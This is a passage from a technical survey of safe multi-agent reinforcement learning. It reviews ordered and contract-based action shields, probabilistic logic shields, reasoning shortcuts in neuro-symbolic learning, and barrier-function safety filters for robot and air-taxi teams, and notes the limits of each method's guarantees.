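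The cars can also be trained in order. Once the shields rule out collisions from behind, each car's observations depend only on the traffic ahead, so the front cars can learn first and keep their policies fixed while the cars behind them learn. This reverses the order in which the cars make their promises. Each car then trains in the same traffic it will meet later, instead of with teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. If every agent finds its best policy and that policy is unique, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can help one agent without hurting another. It may still be poor for the team as a whole, because each agent minimises only its own cost.

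Each run was scored by the sum of the distances between the cars, and lower scores were better. Cars trained in order scored about 26,400, compared with about 71,900 for cars that picked random actions from their masks. The best unshielded policy scored about 16,900 by driving the cars very close together and risking crashes, but most unshielded training runs did much worse because of collision penalties. In a second test, ten chemical production units had to keep their tanks from overflowing or running dry. Training in order produced the best score in this test, 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded policy.

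The method works only if someone can find suitable promises and an order in which to make them. Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand and describe finding them as "an art".

### Contracts whose promises support one another

Some agents' promises depend on each other, so there is no natural order in which to check them. For example, if two robots carry a table and each promises to keep its end level, neither can do so once the other lets go. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows such circular dependencies by checking all the promises together.

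Their contract is a tuple of temporal-logic formulas (φ_1, …, φ_n), one for each agent, which together must imply the team's safety rule. A program combines these promises with the model and searches for a winning region as it would for a single shield, except that it looks for a rectangle of actions instead of a single action:

W_(k+1) = {x in W_k : no promise is broken at x, and for some rectangle R, all of T(x, a) lies in W_k for every joint action a in R}

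Here the state x records the situation and the status of each promise, W_0 contains every state, and T(x, a) is the set of states that could follow x after joint action a. The rectangle R = R_1 × … × R_n must give every agent at least one action. If the starting state is in the final region, the program certifies the contract. It then picks one safe rectangle in each state and uses R_i as agent i's mask, preferring rectangles that give large masks.

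The circularity is harmless here because the program tests every combination of actions that the masks allow. In the two-cart example, the test would show that two masks containing "hold" allow a crash, and the program would reject that rectangle. The proof uses the same step-by-step induction as for a single shield but applies it to all the promises at once, so no promise serves as its own justification.

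Requiring rectangles reduces the team's choice of actions within each state but doesn't shrink the winning region. A single joint action is already a rectangle with one action per agent, so the region is as large as it would be for a central shield enforcing the same promises. At gap 1, with one cart moving and one parked, the program gives the moving cart the mask "brake" and the parked cart the mask "hold".

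Adalat and colleagues illustrate the benefit with Pressure Plate, a grid task with two doors. Each door stays open only while a particular agent, its holder, stands on a plate. A third agent, the runner, has to pass through both doors to reach a goal. The safety rule requires that, until someone reaches the goal, the runner always has a way back through any door it has entered or passed. If the holders might step off at any moment, the runner can never safely enter a doorway, so an ordinary mask keeps it in front of the first door permanently. Under the contract, each holder must stay on its plate until the goal is reached, and the runner must keep its way back open. The runner's mask can then allow it through.

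This contract isn't really circular, because a holder can stay on its plate whatever the others do. Promises made in a fixed order would work just as well, though someone would have to devise them first. The program needed little searching to find this contract, because the designers had already supplied a symbol for "the holder has not abandoned its plate".

### Can an agent work out its own mask?

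The safety proof for contracts assumes that each agent can determine its mask from the active contract and its own observations. Two carts that can see each other can do this easily. In their experiments, Adalat and colleagues give the agents enough extra information to recover their masks, but robots with limited sensors may not have that information.

The 2024 paper by Melcer and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. Two agents each choose between actions a and b. In one state they must choose the same action, and in another they must choose different ones, but only agent 1 can tell the two states apart. If agent 1 always chooses a, agent 2 must choose a in one state and b in the other, but it can't tell which state it is in. The solution is for agent 2 to always choose a and for agent 1 to choose according to the state. Melcer and colleagues find masks that fit together in this way using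 a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The general problem is undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case), so their method sometimes fails even when suitable shields exist.

Poor observation can also make safe masks very restrictive. In one test, two agents on a 6×6 grid could see only adjacent squares unless they used a flashlight, which then had to recharge. With a recharge time of six steps, the average return was −24 for shields without memory, 30 for shields that remembered one step, and 77 for a central shield that could see everything.

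Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each shield a longer memory. The shield tracks every situation consistent with what its agent has observed so far and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. They tested three agents that moved at random on a crowded 4×4 grid. Without shields, the agents collided in 97% of runs. With the more permissive of two shield designs, they never collided, but when they could see only one cell away, 41% of runs reached a point where a shield could not certify any action as safe. Letting the agents see two cells away reduced this to 2%. The more cautious design never ran out of safe actions, but it mostly kept the agents in place, and all three reached their targets in less than 1% of runs.

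### Choosing a contract during training

Several contracts may be safe, but some will earn the team more reward than others. A stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn, so the one with the largest masks isn't necessarily the best. Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of certified contracts before training and let a bandit algorithm choose among them. The algorithm repeatedly picks a contract, balancing trying uncertain ones against repeating those that have done well.

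After a possible warm-up period, the team trains under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records the average reward. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest score:

score(C) = recent average reward under C + β·√(log(1 + N) / N_C)

N_C is the number of blocks trained under contract C, and N is the total for all contracts (or 1, if that is larger). The second term favours contracts that the algorithm has rarely tried, and β sets its strength. Old results gradually lose weight in both the counts and the averages, because the agents' policies keep changing and a contract that did badly early on may do well later.

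The team switches contracts only between episodes, because a switch mid-episode could leave the team in a state from which it can't satisfy the new contract. Every contract in the library is certified for the starting states, so the team is safe throughout training whichever one the algorithm chooses. Between episodes, the agents have to agree on the active contract, but they don't need to communicate while acting.

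The experiments covered six environments and 15 algorithm variants: eight without shields, five with ordinary shields and two with contracts. The environments had two learning agents each, except Pressure Plate, which had three. A shield is "factorised" if each agent's mask must be safe whatever its teammates do. In three of the six environments, no factorised shield could enforce the team's rule.

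| Environment | Safety rule | Factorised shield exists? | Contracts checked | Contracts certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car Platoon | Distances stay within limits | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland | No train gets into a deadlock | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No attempt to load food fails | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connector | Each agent's reserved route stays clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
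| RWARE (a warehouse) | No idle robot blocks a delivery queue | No | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner keeps a way back | No | 2 | 1 |

Connector has the same difficulty as Pressure Plate. An agent can't force a teammate off its reserved route, so it can't guarantee that the route stays clear unless the teammate promises to avoid it. In RWARE, a robot blocking the queue and the robot behind it may have to make matching moves on the same step.

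Where factorised shields existed, Adalat and colleagues report that contracts earned more reward, approaching that of a centrally controlled team with a central shield. The evidence for this encouraging result is thin, because each setting had only three training runs and the rewards appear only as curves. In Pressure Plate, the program certified only one contract, so there were no alternatives for the bandit algorithm to compare, and the ordinary shield used for comparison never let the runner cross.

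Contracts added almost nothing to training time, but that comparison leaves out the time to build the library. For every candidate that implies the team's rule, the program has to search a product that includes the whole team's state. Contracts therefore remove the central controller while the agents are acting, but the calculation beforehand still grows exponentially. The ordered method of Brorholt and colleagues avoids that growth, as long as each agent needs to observe only a small part of the system.

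### An agent that does not run its mask

All these guarantees assume that every agent uses the mask or shield assigned to it. In their 2024 paper, Melcer and colleagues create a protocol "with the assumption that all agents follow it". A robot with faulty software, a vehicle from another company or a human driver might not follow the protocol.

In the two-cart example, relying on a promise gives the team a second joint action but removes its margin for one mistake. Suppose the right cart ignores its mask for one step and holds its speed at gap 2. If neither cart relies on the other, the left cart brakes, the gap falls to 1, and the right cart can still stop. If the left cart relies on the right cart's promise, it may hold its speed too, and they crash immediately.

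The structure of the promises determines how far a failure can spread. With a fixed order, if agent 5 stops using its shield, the promises of agents 1 to 4 still hold, because their shields never relied on agent 5. With a circular contract, the proof covers only steps on which every agent stays within its mask, so one faulty agent can invalidate every promise. The designer can instead treat an unreliable agent as part of the environment, but then no shield may exist for tasks such as Connector.

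### Good behaviour that no contract allows

Adalat and colleagues prove that if some contract in the library permits the best safe policy, then the best policy available under the library is just as good. This follows almost directly from the assumption. In the fully observed, cooperative tasks they study, some best policy always picks the same joint action in a given state. A single joint action is a rectangle, so suitable masks always exist in principle. Whether the library contains a contract that produces them depends on the symbols the designers provide and how far the program searches. In these experiments, the program considered only short formulas and at most about 12,000 candidates. In each environment, no more than two of the certified contracts added any requirement beyond the team's safety rule.

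There is also no proof that the bandit algorithm will settle on the best contract in the library. If it settles on a poor one, or if every contract excludes the best behaviour, the team stays safe, but the learning curve levels off without showing how much reward the agents are missing.

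## What is guaranteed when logic is built into the policy itself?

The masks described so far either allow or forbid each action. That suits a grid world, but a car with an imperfect camera may only detect that there is probably an obstacle ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses a safety rule that returns a probability instead. The paper also makes this calculation a layer of the policy, so that training can adjust the network through it.

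### Reweighting actions by risk

Yang and colleagues write their rules in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. Suppose a network estimates from the camera image a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead, and a rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating then leads to a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the program gives it a safety of 0.28.

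The layer then reweights the policy by these safety values, with the sum running over all actions:

new π(a) = π(a) · P(safe | a) / Σ_b π(b) · P(safe | b)

Here is the calculation for a policy with three actions:

| Action | Policy | Safety | Product | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Turn | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Brake | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

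The products sum to 0.61, the probability that the original policy acts safely. The new policy acts safely with probability 0.79, so each step still has a 21% chance of being unsafe. The car accelerates almost a quarter of the time.

Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe. If P is an action's safety and E is the average under the original policy, the reweighted policy's safety is E[P²]/E[P]. This is at least E[P], because the average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

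This guarantee is much weaker than a shield's theorem because it only compares the new policy with the old one. If training raises the network's preference for accelerating to 0.98 and leaves 0.01 for each of the other actions, the car still accelerates 94% of the time with the layer in place. A network can also cancel the reweighting completely by dividing each preference by the action's safety in advance. The layer rules out an action only if its safety is exactly zero.

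### When the layer becomes a hard mask

If every safety probability is 0 or 1, the layer is an ordinary action mask. With safety probabilities of 0, 1 and 1, the action probabilities in the table become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Accelerating gets probability 0 however high its probability was before.

The guarantee depends on where the zeros and ones come from. If they come from a winning region, the layer enforces the same rule as the shields described earlier, under the same assumptions. With a rule that looks only one step ahead, the agent can still enter a state where a crash is unavoidable. Every action in that state has a safety of 0, so the formula divides by zero.

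Two experiments by Yang and colleagues show how much this matters. In the first, an agent collected stars on a grid with stationary fires, reliable moves and perfect sensors. One step of warning is enough to avoid a stationary fire, and agents with the layer had practically no violations in 600,000 training steps, compared with roughly 13,500 for agents without it. In the second, the danger was a moving ghost. Looking two steps ahead reduced violations only from about 6,400 to about 4,550. A third step reduced them to about 4,000, but a fourth increased the time needed to evaluate the rules from 0.66 to 27 seconds.

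In a car-racing task with incomplete rules, a probabilistic layer did better than a conventional shield that rejected unsafe actions. The rules described where the grass was but left out the car's inertia. Even with perfect sensors, the conventional shield caused more violations than no shield, while the probabilistic layer cut violations by about two thirds. Yang and colleagues suggest that when sensors miss something important, an agent has to act slightly unsafely to learn about it.

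### What the gradient teaches

When a shield rejects actions, many learning algorithms update the network as if it had produced the permitted actions without the shield. Yang and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient for the reweighted policy. They also add a penalty of −α·log P(safe), where P(safe) is the probability that the reweighted policy acts safely and α sets the penalty's strength.

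The penalty lowers the network's preference for any action that is less safe than the new policy's average and raises its preference for safer ones. In the example the average is 0.79, so the preference for accelerating falls and the preferences for the other two actions rise. The program computes the safety of every action, including those the car doesn't take, so the car can learn this without crashing. On average, combining the penalty with the reweighted gradient led to fewer violations than using either alone. But the penalty can be too strong. On the harder racetrack with noisy sensors, raising α from 0.5 to 5 more than quadrupled the violations and cut the reward by about 70%.

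With a hard mask, the network gets no direct signal to lower the probability of a blocked action. The probability it gives that action no longer affects the new policy, and the penalty is always zero because log 1 = 0.

### Teams that play by a rule

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) give each agent in a team its own probabilistic layer. They use policy gradients, as above, and Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict each action's future reward. For Q-learning, they add the same penalty to the network's prediction error. They use "safe" to mean following any rule the designer writes, including a social norm.

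One of their games is the stag hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. They get 5 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares, but a player who hunts the stag alone gets a penalty. In Centipede, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop while a shared pot grows. Whoever stops takes slightly more than half, and if nobody stops, the players split the final pot equally. The third game is a stag hunt on a 5×5 grid, where agents can also harvest plants for a small reward.

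The table gives results for policy-gradient agents, with rewards measured after training:

| Game and rule | Result without layers | Result with layers | Reward without | Reward with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunt: never hunt hares | 1% cooperation | 100% cooperation | 1.99 | 5.00 |
| Centipede: never stop | 83% compliance | 100% compliance | 42.8 | 100.5 |
| Grid, weak rule: hunt the stag once both agents are next to it | 0.09 stags per episode | 12.8 stags | 16.1 | 79.8 |
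| Grid, strong rule: approach the stag, wait, then hunt together | 0.09 stags per episode | 77.3 stags | 16.1 | 393.1 |

The perfect scores in the first two games are guaranteed because each rule forbids every action except one. The grid game is a better test of learning, but its strong rule is nearly a complete strategy, so the large gain in reward mainly shows that the designer's plan was good. The strong rule also didn't prevent the serious mistake of hunting the stag alone. Failed solo hunts rose from 5.5 per episode without layers to 14.3 under the weak rule and 11.1 under the strong one.

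### Do the layers select equilibria?

Chatterji and Acar argue that their layers can select among equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The stag hunt has two such equilibria, one where both agents hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. Agents without layers settled on hares, and the rule moved them to the better equilibrium. This is useful because once both agents hunt the stag, neither would gain by breaking the rule.

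The claim fits the other games less well. In Centipede, the first player stops immediately in equilibrium, so a rule that makes both players continue to the end imposes a different outcome. A player without its layer could gain by stopping just before the end.

A public goods game has the same problem. Two players start each round with two coins, and each can keep its coins or put them in a pot. The game multiplies the pot by a random factor and splits it equally. If the factor averages 1.5, a player who contributes two coins gets back only 1.5 on average from that contribution, so keeping them is better whatever the other player does. Yet the rule favours contributing whenever the estimated average is at least 1. Both players are better off when both follow the rule, but they need the layers to keep them contributing.

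The stag hunt also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player hunts the stag 60% of the time. Chatterji and Acar wrote a rule for this equilibrium and report that agents with it hunted the stag 58% of the time. But as printed, the rule should have no effect. It rates hunting the stag as less safe the further an agent's recent share of stag hunts is from 60%, and hunting hares as less safe the further its share of hare hunts is from 40%. With only two actions, these differences are always equal, so both actions get the same safety, the reweighting cancels out, and something other than the printed rule must explain the 58%.

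### When only some agents have a layer

In a five-player public goods game, Chatterji and Acar varied how many agents had a shield layer that made them always contribute. When the incentives were mixed, each additional shielded agent tended to raise the group's cooperation and reward. The effect was stronger when all the agents shared one network, because updates from shielded agents also changed the policy of the unshielded ones.

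When agents share a network, the shielded agents' rule spreads to the unshielded ones, whether or not it helps. Unshielded agents that shared a network still contributed more, at a loss to themselves, when the pot's multiplier averaged 0.5 and contributions lost half their value. In the grid stag hunt, shielding two of the five agents was enough to make the shared-network team cooperate much more than teams that shared less. But no guarantee covers the unshielded agents, however well training has gone.

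### What the multi-agent theorem covers

Chatterji and Acar prove that a team with layers is at least as safe as the same team without them. The proof applies the single-agent result to each agent separately and measures each agent's safety by that agent's own rules and probabilities. Because the proof compares the same networks with and without layers, it doesn't show that training with layers produces a safer team than training without them. Chatterji and Acar also state that the result doesn't guarantee safety at every step.

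The theorem doesn't cover the combination of the agents' actions. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and collide if both move to the north side or both move to the south side. If each chooses a side at random, they collide half the time. Suppose both robots then get a layer that rates north as 90% safe and south as 50% safe, because it is built on the assumption that the other robot usually keeps south. Each robot now goes north 64% of the time, and they collide 54% of the time. Each robot is safer according to its own model, as the theorem guarantees, but the two collide more often.

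The theorem also states that the team becomes strictly safer whenever some agent's original policy breaks its rule. This part needs an extra condition, because reweighting changes nothing if all of an agent's actions are equally risky.

Chatterji and Acar prove that Q-learning converges to the best safe policy for a single agent that stores its predictions in a table and has perfect safety information. They extend the claim to linear models but not to neural networks. In a single-agent test of balancing a pole near the centre of the screen, the layer did not significantly change the safety of most Q-learning agents, but policy-gradient agents with the layer followed the rule almost perfectly within ten episodes.

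### Learning the symbols from raw states

All these layers need a labelling function, which someone has to write or train beforehand. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train it together with the policy, for a single agent. In one of their tasks, the agent sees a picture of a small Sudoku board with handwritten digits and fills in one cell at a time. The designer supplies rules about which boards are possible (no cell contains two numbers) and which moves are allowed (no 1 in a row or column that already has a 1). The agent has to learn how to read the picture:

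1. A network looks at the picture and sets the probabilities in a logical circuit. The circuit assigns a probability to every possible description of the board, and zero to any description that breaks the rules.
2. For the move the agent made, the program adds up the probabilities of all descriptions under which that move is allowed.
3. The environment reports whether the move led to a violation, and training adjusts the network so that its estimate agrees with this one-bit label.
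4. To choose its next move, the agent takes the most likely description, treats it as true, and masks every move that it forbids.

The label doesn't identify any digit, but the rules let the agent learn a lot from it. After training on a single forbidden move, the method lowered the probability of four related moves, while a Lagrangian method lowered the probability of only the move it was trained on.

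Han and colleagues tested their agent on 16 tasks based on Sudoku, placing queens on a chessboard, and colouring graphs. It broke a rule in 0.1% to 6.1% of training episodes, and its final reward matched or beat that of every other method. On the largest picture-based Sudoku, it broke a rule in 2.5% of episodes, compared with 53.7% for probabilistic logic shields and 100% for standard training.

Even so, the hard mask does not guarantee that the agent never breaks the rules. The agent has to make some forbidden moves to learn what the symbols look like, and most violations come early, before it can recognize them reliably. The mask also uses only the network's most likely reading of each symbol. If the network assigns probability 0.6 to a digit being a 1 and 0.4 to it being a 4, the mask treats it as a 1.

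### Symbols that obey the rules but mean the wrong thing

The circuit guarantees that a description is logically possible, but not that it is true. A network can satisfy every rule and produce correct outputs while its symbols don't have their intended meanings, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time it should. But an ambulance that reuses the network with a rule allowing it to ignore red lights in an emergency may drive into people.

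Marconato and colleagues prove a formula for the number of labellings that produce the right output in every training example. In the car example, a pedestrian may be present or absent and the light may be red or not, which gives four situations. If neither is present, the network must report neither, because the car should go. In each of the other three situations, it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the car will stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 labellings with perfect behaviour, only one of which is correct. Training on more examples of the same four situations can't rule out the other 26.

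One remedy is to restrict the network so that its pedestrian label can depend only on pedestrians and its red-light label only on the light. In the car example, this leaves only the correct labelling. Marconato and colleagues tried this restriction on two tasks with complete training data. It reduced the share of successfully trained models that had learned a shortcut from 83–100% to zero.

The restriction wasn't enough when the data covered only some situations. In a task that involved adding handwritten digits, the training set contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One method scored 99.3 out of 100 for its sums but 0.2 for recognising the digits. Training on several tasks that use the same symbols can help. On another set of digit pairs, models that learned addition alone recognised almost none of the digits correctly, but those that learned addition and multiplication together scored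 above 98.

Marconato and colleagues also tested a system on real driving scenes, with its outputs guaranteed to obey the rules. It scored 71.4 for choosing the right actions but only 39.4 for recognising the 21 concepts behind them, such as whether the road was clear. Training on labelled examples of the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which let a network swap two concepts without breaking any constraint. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), for example, pedestrians and red lights are interchangeable in the driving rule because either one makes the car stop. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes such swaps from cases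 where a network satisfies the rules trivially. A network that never reports a pedestrian, for instance, always satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

Trivial satisfaction is a particular danger for a layer that passes gradients back to its sensors. In the earlier driving example, the penalty falls as the computed probability of safety rises. The network could reduce the penalty by choosing safer actions or by lowering its estimated probability of an obstacle ahead. If that estimate fell from 0.8 to 0, the layer would treat accelerating as completely safe. Yang and colleagues note that gradients can flow back to the sensor network, but in their experiments they trained the sensors first and then froze them, which prevents the problem. Han and colleagues do train the network that reads the board, but they train it on violations reported by the environment, so underestimating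 a danger doesn't improve its score.

A mask can work well even if its symbols are wrong, as long as the rule and the situations stay the same. A team that switches between contracts, as in Adalat and colleagues' method, applies its symbols to a different set of promises each time. If the team had learned those symbols under one contract, a shortcut could go unnoticed until it switched to another.

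### Rules in plain language

*Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses natural-language instructions instead of formal rules. In its system, SMALL, a language model shortens an instruction such as "avoid collisions and blue hazard zones". A text encoder then scores how closely the instruction relates to a written description of each agent's situation, and a small language model classifies whether the agent is violating the instruction. A predicted violation incurs a cost based on the score; otherwise the cost is zero. The agents are trained on these costs with a Lagrangian method, which does not block any actions.

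In one test, two simulated four-legged robots had to reach targets while avoiding hazards and each other. SMALL reduced the average violation score from 22.4 to 5.8, while the reward fell only from 12.5 to 11.6. When Wang and colleagues replaced the encoded instruction with random numbers, the violation score rose to 34.5, which suggests that the instruction's meaning matters. Violations also fell in a driving task with rules from the UK's Highway Code, but the reward was 10–15% lower in some cases.

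The comparison teams also received the encoded instruction, but training didn't penalise them for breaking it. The experiments therefore show that learned costs are better than none, but they don't show whether learned costs are as good as costs written by an expert.

Wang and colleagues state that SMALL provides no formal safety guarantees and suggest combining it with a shield or another certified safety layer. Someone would then have to translate each instruction into a formal rule and connect its words to the agents' observations, which SMALL was designed to avoid.

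## Do guards for moving robots still work when many robots meet?

Action masks suit a robot with five possible moves, but a drone can set its thrust to any value in a range, so its guard is usually a safety filter. Most safety filters use a barrier function to decide which actions are safe.

### Keeping one pair apart

A barrier function h gives every state a number. The number is positive while the robots have some safety margin left, zero at the last state from which they can still avoid a collision, and negative once it is too late. The filter allows h to fall, but only slowly as it nears zero:

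dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant. If the condition holds at every moment, then h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so a margin that starts positive stays positive.

The difficulty lies in finding a function for which the robots can always satisfy this condition. Distance alone doesn't work, for the same reason that the cart's shield had to take speed into account. The barrier used by Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, takes braking into account:

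h = √(2A(d − D)) − c

In this formula, d is the distance between the robots, D is the minimum distance, c is their approach speed, and A is their maximum combined deceleration. The square root is the highest approach speed from which they can stop within the remaining distance d − D.

Suppose robot 2 is standing still in a narrow aisle, and robot 1 is driving towards it at 2 m/s from 4.5 m away. They must stay at least 3 m apart. Each can accelerate by up to 1 m/s² in either direction, so A = 2. The highest safe approach speed is √(2 × 2 × 1.5) = 2.45 m/s, which makes h = 0.45. With γ = 1, the condition requires a combined deceleration of at least 1.18 m/s².

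The filter then solves a small optimisation problem. If the policies propose accelerations p_1 and p_2, it chooses the a_1 and a_2 that minimise

(a_1 − p_1)² + (a_2 − p_2)²

among all the values that satisfy the condition and respect the robots' limits. If robot 1 proposes to keep its speed and robot 2 proposes to stay put, the answer is for robot 1 to brake at 0.59 m/s² and for robot 2 to back away at 0.59 m/s². When the controls affect the motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times per second.

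The robots have enough thrust for this as long as h is not negative. The condition then never requires a deceleration greater than A, and Wu and colleagues prove that each robot can deliver its share.

Some vehicles need a more elaborate barrier. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) study winged air taxis, which can't stop in mid-air and often have to turn to avoid each other. For every relative position, heading and pair of speeds, they calculate how far apart two air taxis can stay if both manoeuvre as well as possible. Subtracting the required minimum distance from this distance gives h. The states where h is at least zero are the continuous counterpart of a shield's winning region. The calculation took less than an hour on one graphics card and only has to run once, before any flight.

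For one pair with known dynamics, this is a proof of safety. Its premises are much like those of a shield. The pair must start with h ≥ 0, and both vehicles must carry out what the filter computes. In the cooperative version, both vehicles solve the same problem and each executes its own half of the solution, so each needs the other's proposed action. If the other vehicle might not cooperate, the filter can guard against the worst actions that vehicle could take, but it then has to keep the two farther apart.

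### Why safe pairs do not make a safe team

Now suppose robot 3 comes from the other end of the aisle, also at 2 m/s and 4.5 m from robot 2. Every pair is inside its safe set. The barrier is 0.45 for each pair that includes robot 2, and 0.90 for robots 1 and 3, which are 9 m apart.

A violation is still unavoidable. At full braking, robots 1 and 3 each need 2 m to stop, or 4 m in total, but robot 2 has only 1.5 m to spare on each side, or 3 m in total. Robot 2 can give one neighbour more room only by taking it from the other. Each pairwise calculation relies on robot 2 backing away from one neighbour, and it can't back away from both at once.

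Control theorists call a state a leaky corner when it satisfies every pairwise safety condition but the robots can't keep satisfying all of them. Choi and colleagues demonstrate one with three simulated air taxis. Two of them started close to the edge of their safe set and used the safety filter to pass each other safely. When the researchers added the third, every pair still started inside its safe set, but the vehicles came too close even though all three were trying to stay apart.

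This problem is worse than the one with separate action masks for two carts, where a safe joint action existed and the carts only needed a way to agree on it. In a leaky corner, no safe course of action exists, even for a central controller with perfect information, so the team has to avoid entering one.

Doing that reliably would require a barrier for all three vehicles together, which is far harder to compute. Five numbers describe the relative state of two air taxis, and a third air taxi adds four more. On a grid with 50 values per number, the table would grow from about 300 million entries to about 2 quadrillion. According to Choi and colleagues, finding the leaky corners without this full calculation is an open problem.

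A more cautious barrier doesn't solve the problem either. If a designer assumed that each robot in the aisle had only half its real braking power, the state above would count as unsafe. But Wu and colleagues prove that for any fixed reduction of this kind, a large enough team has states in which every pairwise barrier is positive and a collision is unavoidable.

Aviation has so far avoided the problem. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, developed in the 1980s, which tells pilots to climb or descend. According to Choi and colleagues, both TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, assume that no conflict involves more than two aircraft. Air traffic planning usually makes that assumption true by spacing aircraft out in advance. The researchers doubt that it would hold for dense air-taxi traffic, with a take-off or landing every 30 seconds at each terminal.

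### Teaching robots to avoid crowds

Choi and colleagues' method tries to prevent encounters between more than two vehicles. They calculate a conflict range, beyond which a neighbour poses no danger even if it behaves as badly as possible. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, this range is 4,600 feet. If at most one neighbour is within the range, a vehicle can cooperate with that neighbour, and all the others can keep clear whatever the vehicle does.

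The method has three layers:

- During training, a vehicle pays a penalty when two or more others are within its conflict range and getting closer. A single neighbour costs nothing, since the filter can handle one.
- In operation, each vehicle finds the neighbour with the lowest barrier value, which is the most urgent one.
- The filter then corrects the vehicle's action to keep that pair apart.

The filter is off for the first half of training. The minimum distance then grows gradually from zero to its full value, so the policy can learn the task before the filter restricts it.

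In simulations with up to six small drones, which can stop and hover, the filter prevented violations under every training method unless the drones started too close together. Training mainly affected efficiency. In a real-world test, three drones had to pass through the same two waypoints. With the layered method, they finished in 12.95 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter, they took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint during the flight and it had to come round again. An external camera system supplied the drones' positions, so the test did not cover their own sensors.

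In the harder air taxi test, Choi and colleagues simulated two situations over the San Francisco Bay Area. In the first, eight vehicles merge into a single corridor, and in the second, two corridors with 16 vehicles cross. The table gives averages over 25 runs. "Too close" is the share of recorded moments when vehicles were below the minimum distance, and "crowded" is the share when several vehicles were inside the conflict range.

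| Situation | Training | Travel time | Too close | Crowded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging | Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Filter and crowding penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No filter, no penalty | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter only | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing | Filter and crowding penalty | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

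The full method was the fastest in both situations, and it more than halved near-collisions in the merging traffic. But at the crossing, it was barely safer than a policy trained without a filter or a penalty. Training with the filter alone more than doubled near-collisions there, which suggests that a policy can learn to fly efficiently with a filter and still get into situations the filter can't resolve.

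None of the methods eliminated near-collisions, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they would. The conflict-free condition covers only conflicts between one vehicle and its neighbours, so the neighbours may still conflict with each other. Choi and colleagues state that their guarantee is limited to pairs of vehicles.

### Finding out which constraints conflict

When a filter can't satisfy all its constraints, the optimisation simply reports that there is no solution. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, developed a test that also shows why. It compares what the constraints demand with what the robots' motors can supply:

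reserve = min over weights λ of [supply(λ) − demand(λ)]

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. For each choice of weights, the demand is the weighted sum of the accelerations that the constraints require, and the supply is the most that the robots together can contribute to that sum. The filter has a solution exactly when the reserve is zero or more.

In the aisle, robot 2's pair with each neighbour requires a deceleration of 1.18 m/s². Either pair alone could supply 2 m/s². But if both constraints get a weight of one half, robot 2's contributions cancel out, because whatever it adds to one pair it takes from the other. The two outer robots can supply only 1 m/s² to the weighted sum, which is less than the required 1.18 m/s², so the reserve is −0.18 m/s². The weights also show which constraints conflict, since only those that contribute to the conflict get a positive weight.

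Sah and Keshavan tested this diagnosis on 52 conflicts among 6 to 16 simulated vehicles, with between 8 and 78 pairs to keep apart. Relaxing the constraint on the pair it identified made the filter solvable again in 94% of cases, and the three failures each involved a second conflict. Simple rules of thumb, such as relaxing the closest pair or the one with the lowest barrier value, worked in only 4–6%. In one example with ten vehicles and 24 pairs, a single pair caused the entire conflict, and it wasn't the closest one. The diagnosis can help engineers find the problem, but relaxing a constraint lets that pair come closer than the rule allows, so it doesn't make the team safe.

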